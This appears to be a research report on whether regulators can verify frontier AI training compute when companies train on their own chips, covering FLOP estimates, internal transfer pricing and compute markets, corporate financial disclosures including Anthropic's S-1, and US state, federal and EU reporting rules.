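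*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic must therefore be able to add up at least the main stages of each model's training well enough to place the model above or below the threshold. It is unclear whether the total also includes synthetic data, abandoned runs or the training of any larger model that a smaller one learned from.

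The comments under backslashN's post show how little outsiders can determine. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision, reconsidered after Kaplan's statement. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic may have used 16-bit numbers, a smaller model and less data for its size, which would halve the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Both accounts were plausible given the public information. Nesov also points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from one of them.

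Knowing the cost of a run doesn't narrow down its size much either. Anthropic said in early 2025, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Suppose an outsider knew only that a run on H100s had cost between $40 million and $80 million. At $4 an hour, $40 million buys 10 million chip-hours, which at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation gives about 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, $80 million buys 40 million chip-hours, which at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost is therefore compatible with anything from the European threshold to well above the American one.

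Kaplan's statement is also a reason to care less about the exact total. He credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, with most of the recent growth in what models can do. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP one year might need a third of that the next. Even perfect logs would then record only about 10^26 FLOP for the newer model, although it was just as capable. backslashN called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov was less pessimistic, replying that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

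OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that laboratories use pre-training loss to set common limits. A company can read the loss from its own training records, and it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But it doesn't measure anything that happens in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but Radar Digital reports that it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

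In September 2026 Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a statement quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). This is compatible with Kaplan's view, because Anthropic was discussing how a company divides its compute between activities, which doesn't require deciding which experiment belongs to which model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access to its internal systems and data, to check these figures.

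## How does a research division pay for chips its own company owns?

When a research division uses chips its company already owns, no money leaves the company for that use. The finance department can still count the use as a cost to the division, and how it does so affects what researchers do and what the ledger shows.

Under chargeback, the division's budget pays for the shared resources it uses. A company can instead report each division's use without charging its budget, which is often called showback, or it can pay for all the chips centrally and limit use with quotas. Chargeback also requires a transfer price, the price one part of the company charges another.

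### Cost or market price

The main candidates for the transfer price are what the chips cost the company and what an outside customer would pay for them. In a hypothetical example, a research division uses 10 million chip-hours that cost $1 each to provide and would sell for $3 each.

| Arrangement | Charge to research | Likely effect on researchers | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback at cost | $10 million | They economise somewhat, but ignore what customers would have paid | A ledger entry for the division |
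| Chargeback at the customer price | $30 million | They drop projects that aren't worth $3 an hour | A ledger entry three times as large for the same use |
| Showback | None | They may save chips if managers read the statements | A usage statement, but no charge |
| Central budget | None | They ask for as many chips as they can get | One cost for the whole company; nothing for the division |

According to textbooks, the internal price of a chip should reflect what the company gives up by using it. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, that is little more than the cost of electricity, but if a customer is waiting for it, the company gives up the $3 that customer would pay. Google and Microsoft both turned away cloud business in 2026, which is an argument for charging their researchers the customer price.

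The argument against charging the research division a higher price for chips is that a better model may help every product the company sells, while only the division would pay for it. Managers could solve this by giving the division a larger budget, but $30 million at $3 per chip-hour buys the same amount of computing as $10 million at $1. The higher price changes behaviour only if researchers can spend what they save on something else, such as staff.

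A ledger entry is therefore hard to convert into chip-hours. At an internal price of $1 per chip-hour, a $10 million entry covers 10 million chip-hours. On H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, over the European Union's threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, the same entry covers a third as much, about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. A regulator would also need the company's internal price list, including the dates of any price changes.

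Even the cost of a chip-hour depends on accounting choices. Much of it is depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over the years the company expects to use it. An accelerator bought for $30,000 (again an invented figure) costs about 86 cents an hour over four years and 57 cents over six. Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023. A change like that could cut the depreciation in a research division's bill by a third even if its researchers ran the same number of jobs. The company also has to decide who pays for idle hours.

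### Google's two internal markets

Google has tried letting its own staff bid for computing capacity. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which engineering teams received "budget dollars" and used them to buy and sell quotas for ordinary processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. The experiment did not include accelerators.

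Google previously sold these resources to its teams at a fixed price. In the experiment, it set each resource's starting price by multiplying its known cost by a number that was higher for busier clusters. Prices therefore started above cost in crowded clusters and at or below cost in empty ones. Each team entered the bundle of resources it wanted and the most it would pay. Software then raised the price of any resource whose demand exceeded supply, round by round, until none did. All winners paid the same price per unit of a given resource, and each team got either its whole bundle or nothing.

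The all-or-nothing rule suits jobs that need many machines at once, but it can waste capacity. Suppose 100 units are for sale. Team A wants 60 at up to $2 each, Team B wants 50 at up to $1.50, and Team C wants 40 at up to $1.20. The price has to pass $1.50 before demand falls below 100. By then only Team A is left, and 40 units go unsold, although Team C would have bought them at $1.20. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a workable set of prices, but not necessarily the best one.

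Google ran six of these auctions over several months, and a typical one had about 100 bidders. Some large teams sold their quota in crowded clusters and moved to emptier ones. Others stayed and paid well above the going rate in other clusters, presumably because moving their software would have cost more. Teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Stokely and colleagues write that this led Google to design a sturdier budgeting process, partly to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

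An auction is useful as a record because the losing bids show who wanted capacity and did not get it. Google publishes no such record for its AI chips today. The bids would need careful reading, since one engineering team could appear as several bidders if it wanted capacity in several clusters. They also contain a price and a quantity but no reason for the request.

In the later market at Google Brain, individual researchers spent their credits on chips at a price that moved with demand, according to Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie in Bloomberg interviews republished by The Star. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, which Goldie remembered as a powerful way to "bond together and make something happen".

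This was a sensible use of credits that would otherwise have sat idle, but it means the account charged might not belong to the person using the chips. If five researchers each had credits for 2,000 chip-hours a week, one of them could use all five sets of credits to run a 10,000 chip-hour job, which would appear as five charges of 2,000. Someone looking for large jobs in the credit accounts alone would miss it. Some bank clients split their transactions in a similar way to stay under the reporting threshold, although Brain's researchers had nothing to hide.

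The scheduler's log would help if it recorded both the person who submitted the job and the account charged, as Borg's did. It is unclear whether a Brain researcher who borrowed credits submitted the job under their own name. The changing price is also a problem, because 1,000 credits spent on a quiet night might have bought far more chip-hours than 1,000 spent before a conference deadline. Credits also need not be money, so a company can issue and cancel them without its finance department recording anything.

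### What the annual reports leave out

Listed companies in the United States must publish results for each of their segments, the main parts of the business. Accounting rules base these segments on the reports that senior executives use to divide resources. The annual reports of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon for 2024 contain clues about how the companies assign the cost of in-house training, but none gives a figure for it.

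Alphabet comes closest to disclosing how it does this. It charges Google Services (which includes Search and YouTube) and Google Cloud for the computing infrastructure they use. It reports the cost of certain shared AI research, including the development of its general AI models, separately under "Alphabet-level activities", along with most of Google DeepMind's costs. To report this way, the company's accountants must be able to separate, at least roughly, the cost of developing Gemini from the cost of running it for customers.

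Alphabet-level activities had an operating loss of about $10.5 billion in 2024. That figure includes researchers' pay, philanthropy, some legal and personnel costs, and some fines, and Alphabet does not say how much of it came from chip costs. The figure isn't a firm upper limit on AI research spending, because it includes only "certain" shared research.

Comparing costs across years can also mislead. DeepMind was part of a segment called Other Bets until 2023, when Alphabet moved it to the company-wide, or Alphabet-level, category. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Alphabet moved Brain's costs there too, from Google Services. In 2024 it moved more model developers from Google Research into Google DeepMind without restating the earlier figures. Part of any rise in Alphabet-level costs around those dates came from these transfers, and a reader could easily mistake it for a larger training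 budget.

| Company | How it assigns shared costs | Where AI research appears | What a reader cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Segments bear the cost of the infrastructure they use | Largely in Alphabet-level activities | The share that paid for chips; the cost of any one model |
| Microsoft | Directly where it can; some company-wide costs by headcount or gross margin | Spread across the segments, with no separate line | Depreciation by segment, and so the cost of chips used for research |
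| Amazon | By usage, generally in the segment where the cost arises | Within a very large "technology and infrastructure" expense | The cost of developing the Nova models |

Microsoft states that it is impracticable to identify how much depreciation each segment's result includes. The price of a chip enters the accounts mainly as depreciation, so a reader can't work out what Microsoft's own researchers used. Microsoft's engineers presumably know much more, because they have to track which GPUs are assigned to which jobs.

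Amazon reports no internal revenue between its segments. When the retail business uses GPUs in an AWS data centre, Amazon assigns it a share of the cost, and AWS does not record a sale. AWS's published revenue, which people usually take as a measure of its size, therefore excludes Amazon's own use.

### DeepMind's British accounts

British companies, including subsidiaries of foreign groups, file public accounts. Those of DeepMind Technologies, the laboratory's British company, are a rare public example of charges between parts of Alphabet. They show that turnover rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020. Almost all of the 2020 turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research.

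DeepMind's expenses rose by only about 9% over the same period, from £717 million to £780 million, and it went from a loss of £477 million to a profit of £44 million. Alphabet probably changed how it paid, since DeepMind's research is very unlikely to have become three times as valuable in a year. Turnover in 2020 was about 6% more than expenses, which looks like a cost-plus arrangement, where one company in a group reimburses another's costs and adds a small margin. Groups often choose this method for research because tax authorities expect related companies in different countries to charge each other what unrelated ones would.

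If so, the turnover follows from DeepMind's costs and the agreed margin, and doesn't show how much computing the laboratory used. The expenses might not be a much better guide. If an American subsidiary owned the chips and paid for the electricity, the cost of a run that London researchers designed might never have entered the British company's books. DeepMind may instead have paid another Alphabet company for computing, which would leave something like an invoice, but the published totals aren't enough to tell which happened.

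### Why Anthropic's accounts show more

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

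No large cloud company publishes a comparable split. Google came closest when it said that Cloud would get about half of its machine-learning compute, but that figure doesn't separate research from Google's other uses.

The difference comes mainly from who owns the chips, not from how open the companies are. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so using them creates a bill from another company. That bill has to appear in its accounts, and it is large enough to matter to anyone thinking of buying the shares. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls computing capacity the company's largest expense. He counts seven contracts, together worth $630 billion, with suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that spending. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, the S-1 filing also gives the amount promised to each partner, including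 about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google TPU systems through the chip company Broadcom.

The financial records for a TPU can therefore differ greatly depending on who uses it. If Anthropic rents it, the charge appears in Anthropic's accounts and the income in its supplier's. If Google DeepMind uses the same TPU, the chip is one of Alphabet's many assets, and any charge for it stays inside the company.

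OpenAI's accounts follow the same pattern as Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises press reports of OpenAI's audited statement. According to those reports, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft. Some of that money was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing. Outsiders can still use the payments as a starting point for estimating OpenAI's computing costs, but they have no equivalent for Microsoft's own models.

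Anthropic's split has limits too. It is an estimate, probably because the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard warning that no regulator, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, has judged the document's accuracy, although a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued.

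The research figure also gives almost no information about individual models. At $2 to $4 for the equivalent of an H100-hour, $4.5 billion would buy between 1.1 billion and 2.3 billion chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the money would cover roughly 16 to 32 such runs. Yet Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of the money must have gone on experiments, models that Anthropic hasn't released, or other research, and the accounts don't show how much went to each.

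Spending can be a poor measure of computing even when a company buys from an outside supplier. Anthropic's compute expense rose to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, from about $5.6 billion in the second. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, reports that Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. If that capacity cost twice the normal rate and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, the amount of computing it bought rose by only about a third, while its bill rose by about three-quarters.

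This relative openness may not last. Tully reports that Anthropic has in some cases begun to buy the chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies operate. Depreciation would then replace part of the supplier's bill. Anthropic could still publish the split between research and customers, but outsiders would have fewer invoices to check it against for the chips Anthropic owned.

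### What a finance ledger adds

An internal ledger contains far more detail than published accounts, and it has an advantage over the scheduler's log because different people keep it. If an engineer deletes a job from the log, the accountants still have to assign the cost of the chips to someone. If a company's accelerators cost $20 billion a year and it charges its divisions only $17 billion, someone has to explain the missing $3 billion, which might be idle time. This check works only if the company charges for all use. If it pays for the chips from a central budget, nobody has to divide the $20 billion among divisions.

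Financial audits give limited assurance that a company has charged training costs to the right team. Auditors look for errors in the published figures that are large enough to matter to investors, and Alphabet's costs in 2024 came to more than $230 billion. If its accountants charged $30 million of training to the wrong research team, the error would be far too small to concern the auditors. It would also cancel out in the company's total, because one team would be overcharged by the same amount that another was undercharged. Charges that cross a border get closer attention because they affect how much tax the group pays in each country, but tax inspectors check whether the price was fair and have no particular reason to ask what the model could do.

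The larger weakness is that a ledger records how much was spent but little about what the chips were used for. A typical entry has an amount, a period, a department and perhaps a project code. An entry labelled "Gemini research" could cover pre-training, a safety test or a failed experiment. A company could improve on this with little effort by giving each approved training run its own code and requiring every related job to carry it. An auditor could then total the charges for each run and check the logs against them.

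Even then the information might arrive late. Finance departments usually close their books monthly or quarterly, so a 90-day run could be nearly over before its full cost was visible.

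## Which internal compute records can regulators already obtain?

Regulators already have authority over companies that train models on their own chips, but they rarely have a right to see how much compute a training run used. The European Union requires developers to document the compute used. The US government collected some information on large runs in 2024, then dropped the programme. California, New York and Illinois regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, but none requires developers to report the amount. Competition and consumer authorities can demand almost any internal record, but only after they have opened an inquiry.

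### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

The executive order of October 2023, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks as defunct, told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general-purpose models had to report their training activities, model-weight security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Neither duty depended on a cloud contract, so the order covered Google training on its own TPUs as well as start-ups renting GPUs.

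The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. The department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act allows the president to inspect companies' "books, records, and other writings" and premises, take sworn testimony, and require companies to keep records and submit reports. Those powers are broad enough to cover all four kinds of internal record: allocation decisions, approvals, job logs and ledger entries.

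The department used them on 26 January 2024, when it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. This seems to be the only time the US government has systematically collected information about in-house training. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much detail on compute they contain.

In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports regular. A US company would have had to notify it every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

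- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between its machines

The second threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at the chip's peak 16-bit speed, or about half as many at its peak 8-bit speed. The draft did not specify a precision, so a company with 60,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was too small to report, though a training run on it might still have needed a notice.

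The notice only had to identify the activity. The department would then have sent questions, which had to cover current and planned training, and given the company 30 days to answer. The draft did not specify job logs or ledger entries, although the department could have asked for either. A company reporting six months ahead would mainly have needed its capacity plan.

The reporting schedule worked well for runs planned far in advance. A company that intended to start a run in September would have reported it by 15 April. But if executives had decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, the next notice would not have been due until 15 July, and the run would have ended on 30 July. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions, so it might not have supplied any details until mid-August. Companies probably seldom decide so late, because frontier runs need so many chips.

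The draft was also unclear about which operations to count together. Its threshold applied to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might have counted them as two runs, each under the threshold.

The time required was not much of an objection. The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

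President Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The department had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a president could order another survey without a new law as long as the Act remains in force. Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

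### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Trump signed a different order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. A company that trains on its own chips can take part, but the order does not mention compute records.

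The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their ability in cyberattacks rather than on compute. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development, so the government may learn early about some models and what they can do, but not necessarily how many chips trained them. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

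The framework might require more, but the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In late October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

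According to Bot Mutiny, the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. A document that short has little room for a detailed system of compute reports, although the agencies could have set one out elsewhere.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers. If developers feel unable to refuse, officials could also ask them for training records, though there is no public evidence that officials have done so.

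### Three state laws that depend on compute but don't collect it

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, which avoids the ambiguity in the federal draft. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, whether it owns or rents the chips.

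None of these laws requires the company to report the total. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require training compute, the number of chips or the dates of the training run. New York and Illinois require nearly the same information as California.

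The three statutes don't require developers to keep compute records either. Their main retention rule requires a company to keep for five years any material it removes from a published document, so the rule doesn't cover compute information that was never in the document.

A developer still has to know its compute total to decide whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. If Anthropic and the states count compute the same way, those models are not frontier models under these laws. A state that doubted the count would have no filed figure to compare it with.

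California's legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

The states receive some information about unreleased models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries can show that a safety review took place, but they need not include the approval itself or the size of the training run.

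#### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, New York will also collect identity details like those in a customer record. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must file its names, addresses, main owners and contacts with an office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5%. A publicly traded company has to name only owners with 50% or more, so Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would presumably have no owners to name.

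The office may decide what else the statement must contain, and it can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use these powers to ask developers to report training compute without a new law, although a developer might challenge the request in court. Illinois will require a similar statement from the same date, and its emergency management agency can also decide what information it contains.

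Finance records would also have mattered under the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Whether an in-house run met the cost threshold could have depended on the transfer price the company used. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million H100-hours, which would have cost $70 million at an internal cost of $1 an hour and $210 million at a customer price of $3. The law would have covered the run only at the higher price.

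*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The final law has no cost threshold. The amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue much more easily than its compute, but revenue gives no information about a particular training run.

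#### Illinois's outside auditors

Illinois gives outsiders the most access to records. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique among the three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no copies.

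The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act's safety and transparency rules, and the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The rules require the developer to describe how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, so the auditor should see some safety approvals. The Act does not require approval before training, so there may be no training approval to inspect.

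An auditor might use compute records indirectly. To check whether a developer had reported on every frontier model, the auditor would need the total training compute for each of the developer's large models, and perhaps the job logs behind those totals. The Act doesn't mention this check, and an auditor could reasonably accept the developer's own list. Either way, the state receives a redacted report and the company keeps the logs.

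### The European Union's compute figures

Of the laws in force covered here, only the EU's AI Act specifically requires a developer to document training compute. It applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they trained it and whoever owned the chips.

The Act may not cover a model that never leaves the company. Its recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, treat a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a product sold in the EU. They make an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A hyperscaler could argue that this exception covers a model it used only to speed up its own research.

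The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to Recital 112, the developer can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold, because training involves considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources".

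This treats the allocation decision as evidence of a run's future size but doesn't require a company to record the decision or send it to anyone. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company should also estimate the total compute before starting a large pre-training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

The Commission could hear of a training run before it begins if the two weeks for giving notice start when the company estimates the run's compute. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace passes 10^25 on the ninth day, so if the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive on day 23.

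Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the training time. They give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, is more specific and covers the type of hardware, the number of chip-days, the total compute and the method used to measure it.

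An official who knew the run's numerical precision could calculate its utilisation from those fields. An implausible result, such as 5% or 90%, would be a reason to ask for the job logs, although the company would still supply all the figures.

The Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That could include job logs, training-run approvals or even ledger entries, if they help determine whether the developer followed the Act. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

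These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not change the compute threshold or the duty to notify. They mainly concerned other matters, such as postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems.

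There seems to be no public case yet of the Commission demanding a hyperscaler's job logs. But it has obtained access to a model by agreement. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed such an arrangement for Anthropic's Mythos model on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

### What investigators can demand

Securities law applies most directly to a company's accounting records. Companies listed in the United States must keep books that reflect their transactions and assets accurately and in reasonable detail. The Securities and Exchange Commission can subpoena those books in an investigation. But the rule exists to protect investors, and it doesn't require a company to assign its chip costs to individual training runs.

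Competition authorities can ask about chips more directly. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, using a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The staff report of January 2025 dealt mainly with deals between separate companies, where contracts already exist. The same power could cover how a cloud company divides chips between its customers and its own researchers, which matters for competition because a shortage might give the company a way to hold back rivals.

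A separate FTC inquiry into Microsoft bears more directly on in-house training. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the agency had demanded extensive records of the company's AI operations, including what it cost to train models. The demand also covered Microsoft's data centres and its difficulty in finding enough computing power for customers. Answering it would probably require ledger entries and capacity plans. The inquiry shows what a regulator can ask for, but Microsoft's response is not public, so it is unclear what the FTC received.

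Courts have obtained internal documents on related subjects. In the US government's case against Google over search, the court released a 2019 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates. Scott wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its version of a Google language model because its own infrastructure was not good enough. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later revealed emails from around 2018 in which Microsoft executives debated whether to keep supplying OpenAI with discounted cloud computing.

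The Musk emails are the clearest public example of a court obtaining internal discussion of who should get a cloud company's capacity. They concern an outside customer, though, and Scott's email describes a shortage, not how Microsoft divided its machines. No public case seems to have produced a hyperscaler's full allocation plan or the scheduler's log of a frontier training run.

Regulators can also seek records under consumer protection law. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These could include approvals of training runs, because a safety incident may lead to a decision to continue or pause a run. Both companies rent much of their computing power, and there is no report that the FTC asked how they allocate it.

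These inquiries can reveal more detail than any routine filing, but investigators need a legal question to which the records are relevant, and they usually start work after the event. A company normally has to preserve relevant documents once it expects an investigation, but it can't produce a log it deleted a year earlier under its ordinary retention policy.

### The routes compared

In the table, "on request" means that the authority has to ask and show that the record is relevant to its task.

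| Route | Allocation decision | Approval | Job log | Ledger entry | When, and who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal scheme, 2023 to 2025 | Planned large runs and clusters, in outline | On request | On request | On request | Survey in January 2024; quarterly reports never began; Commerce Department, in confidence |
| June 2026 framework | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | Voluntary model access before release; federal agencies |
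| California SB 53 | No | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | No | Normally every three months; Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if the state adds a rule | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Only if the state adds a rule | Only if the state adds a rule | From January 2027; Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the auditor needs it | Some safety approvals, through the audit | Only if the auditor needs it | Unlikely | Audits from 2028; the auditor sees records, the state a redacted report |
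| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through notice of a planned run | On request | Compute total and training time documented; logs on request | On request | Notice within two weeks; European Commission |
| US securities law | No | No | No | Accurate books required, but not by training run | During an investigation; Securities and Exchange Commission |
| FTC inquiries and court cases | On request | On request | On request | On request | Usually after the event; investigators or the court, and sometimes the public |

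## Could internal records serve regulators as customer records do?

Customer records help a regulator in five ways. They identify who is responsible for a training run, show roughly how large it was, preserve evidence, give the cloud company grounds to refuse service, and provide a second company's account of what happened. Internal records can identify people, show scale and preserve evidence at least as well, if a company keeps them carefully. They can't provide a second company's account, because an in-house run involves only one company.

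| Record | Who is responsible? | How large was the run? | Does evidence last? | Grounds to refuse? | A second party's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer record | The client and its owners | Billed chip-hours | Two years after the account closed, under the 2024 draft | Yes, the provider can cut off service | Yes |
| Allocation decision | The division, and whoever granted the chips | An upper limit, known in advance | Only if someone writes it down | Yes, by withholding chips | No |
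| Approval | The person who signed | The planned size, if the form asks for it | Only if the company requires a written decision | Yes, if it must come before launch | No |
| Job log | The user and team account | Chip-hours; FLOP less reliably | Detailed, but the company may delete it | The scheduler can reject a job over quota | No |
| Ledger entry | The department charged | Weak without the internal price | Usually for years | No, the charge comes afterwards | Partly, through outside auditors |

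Identity is the easiest of these to establish. Know-your-customer rules exist mainly because clients can hide behind other companies, but Google DeepMind's owner is already known. It would be more useful for a regulator to know which executive approved the run, because it could ask that person to explain the decision.

A cloud company will find it harder to refuse its own researchers than a suspicious client. Refusing the client loses a sale, but a manager who refuses the researchers may delay the company's next flagship model, and more senior executives can overrule the decision. An internal approval rule gives the manager grounds to refuse but little incentive.

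### One company keeps every copy

When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud provider, both companies count the hours, and each can lose money if the other's count is wrong. If the provider's invoices show 130 million chip-hours and the laboratory's accounts show 100 million, a regulator can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about AI. An in-house run can also leave several records, but the people who keep them all work for the same company. If legal duties begin at a compute threshold, that company has a reason to prefer a low figure.

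Tax collection gives some idea of how much a second party matters. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014 to 2016 taxpayers misreported about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. For income that nobody else reports in any detail, such as the earnings of many sole traders, the figure was 55%. The gap would probably be much smaller for a hyperscaler, because many employees would have to know about a false figure and some might object. Still, the tax figures are a good reason not to treat a company's own count as equal to an invoice.

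Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives two outside estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The first, based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The second, based on its reported spending on cloud computing, is 1.64 million. Both estimates are rough, but they nearly agree even though they rely on different evidence.

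The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. This discrepancy is still useful because it shows what to investigate. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips.

Google DeepMind gets its chips from its parent company, so it has no comparable cloud bill. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business, which makes it hard to say how much should count as DeepMind's own.

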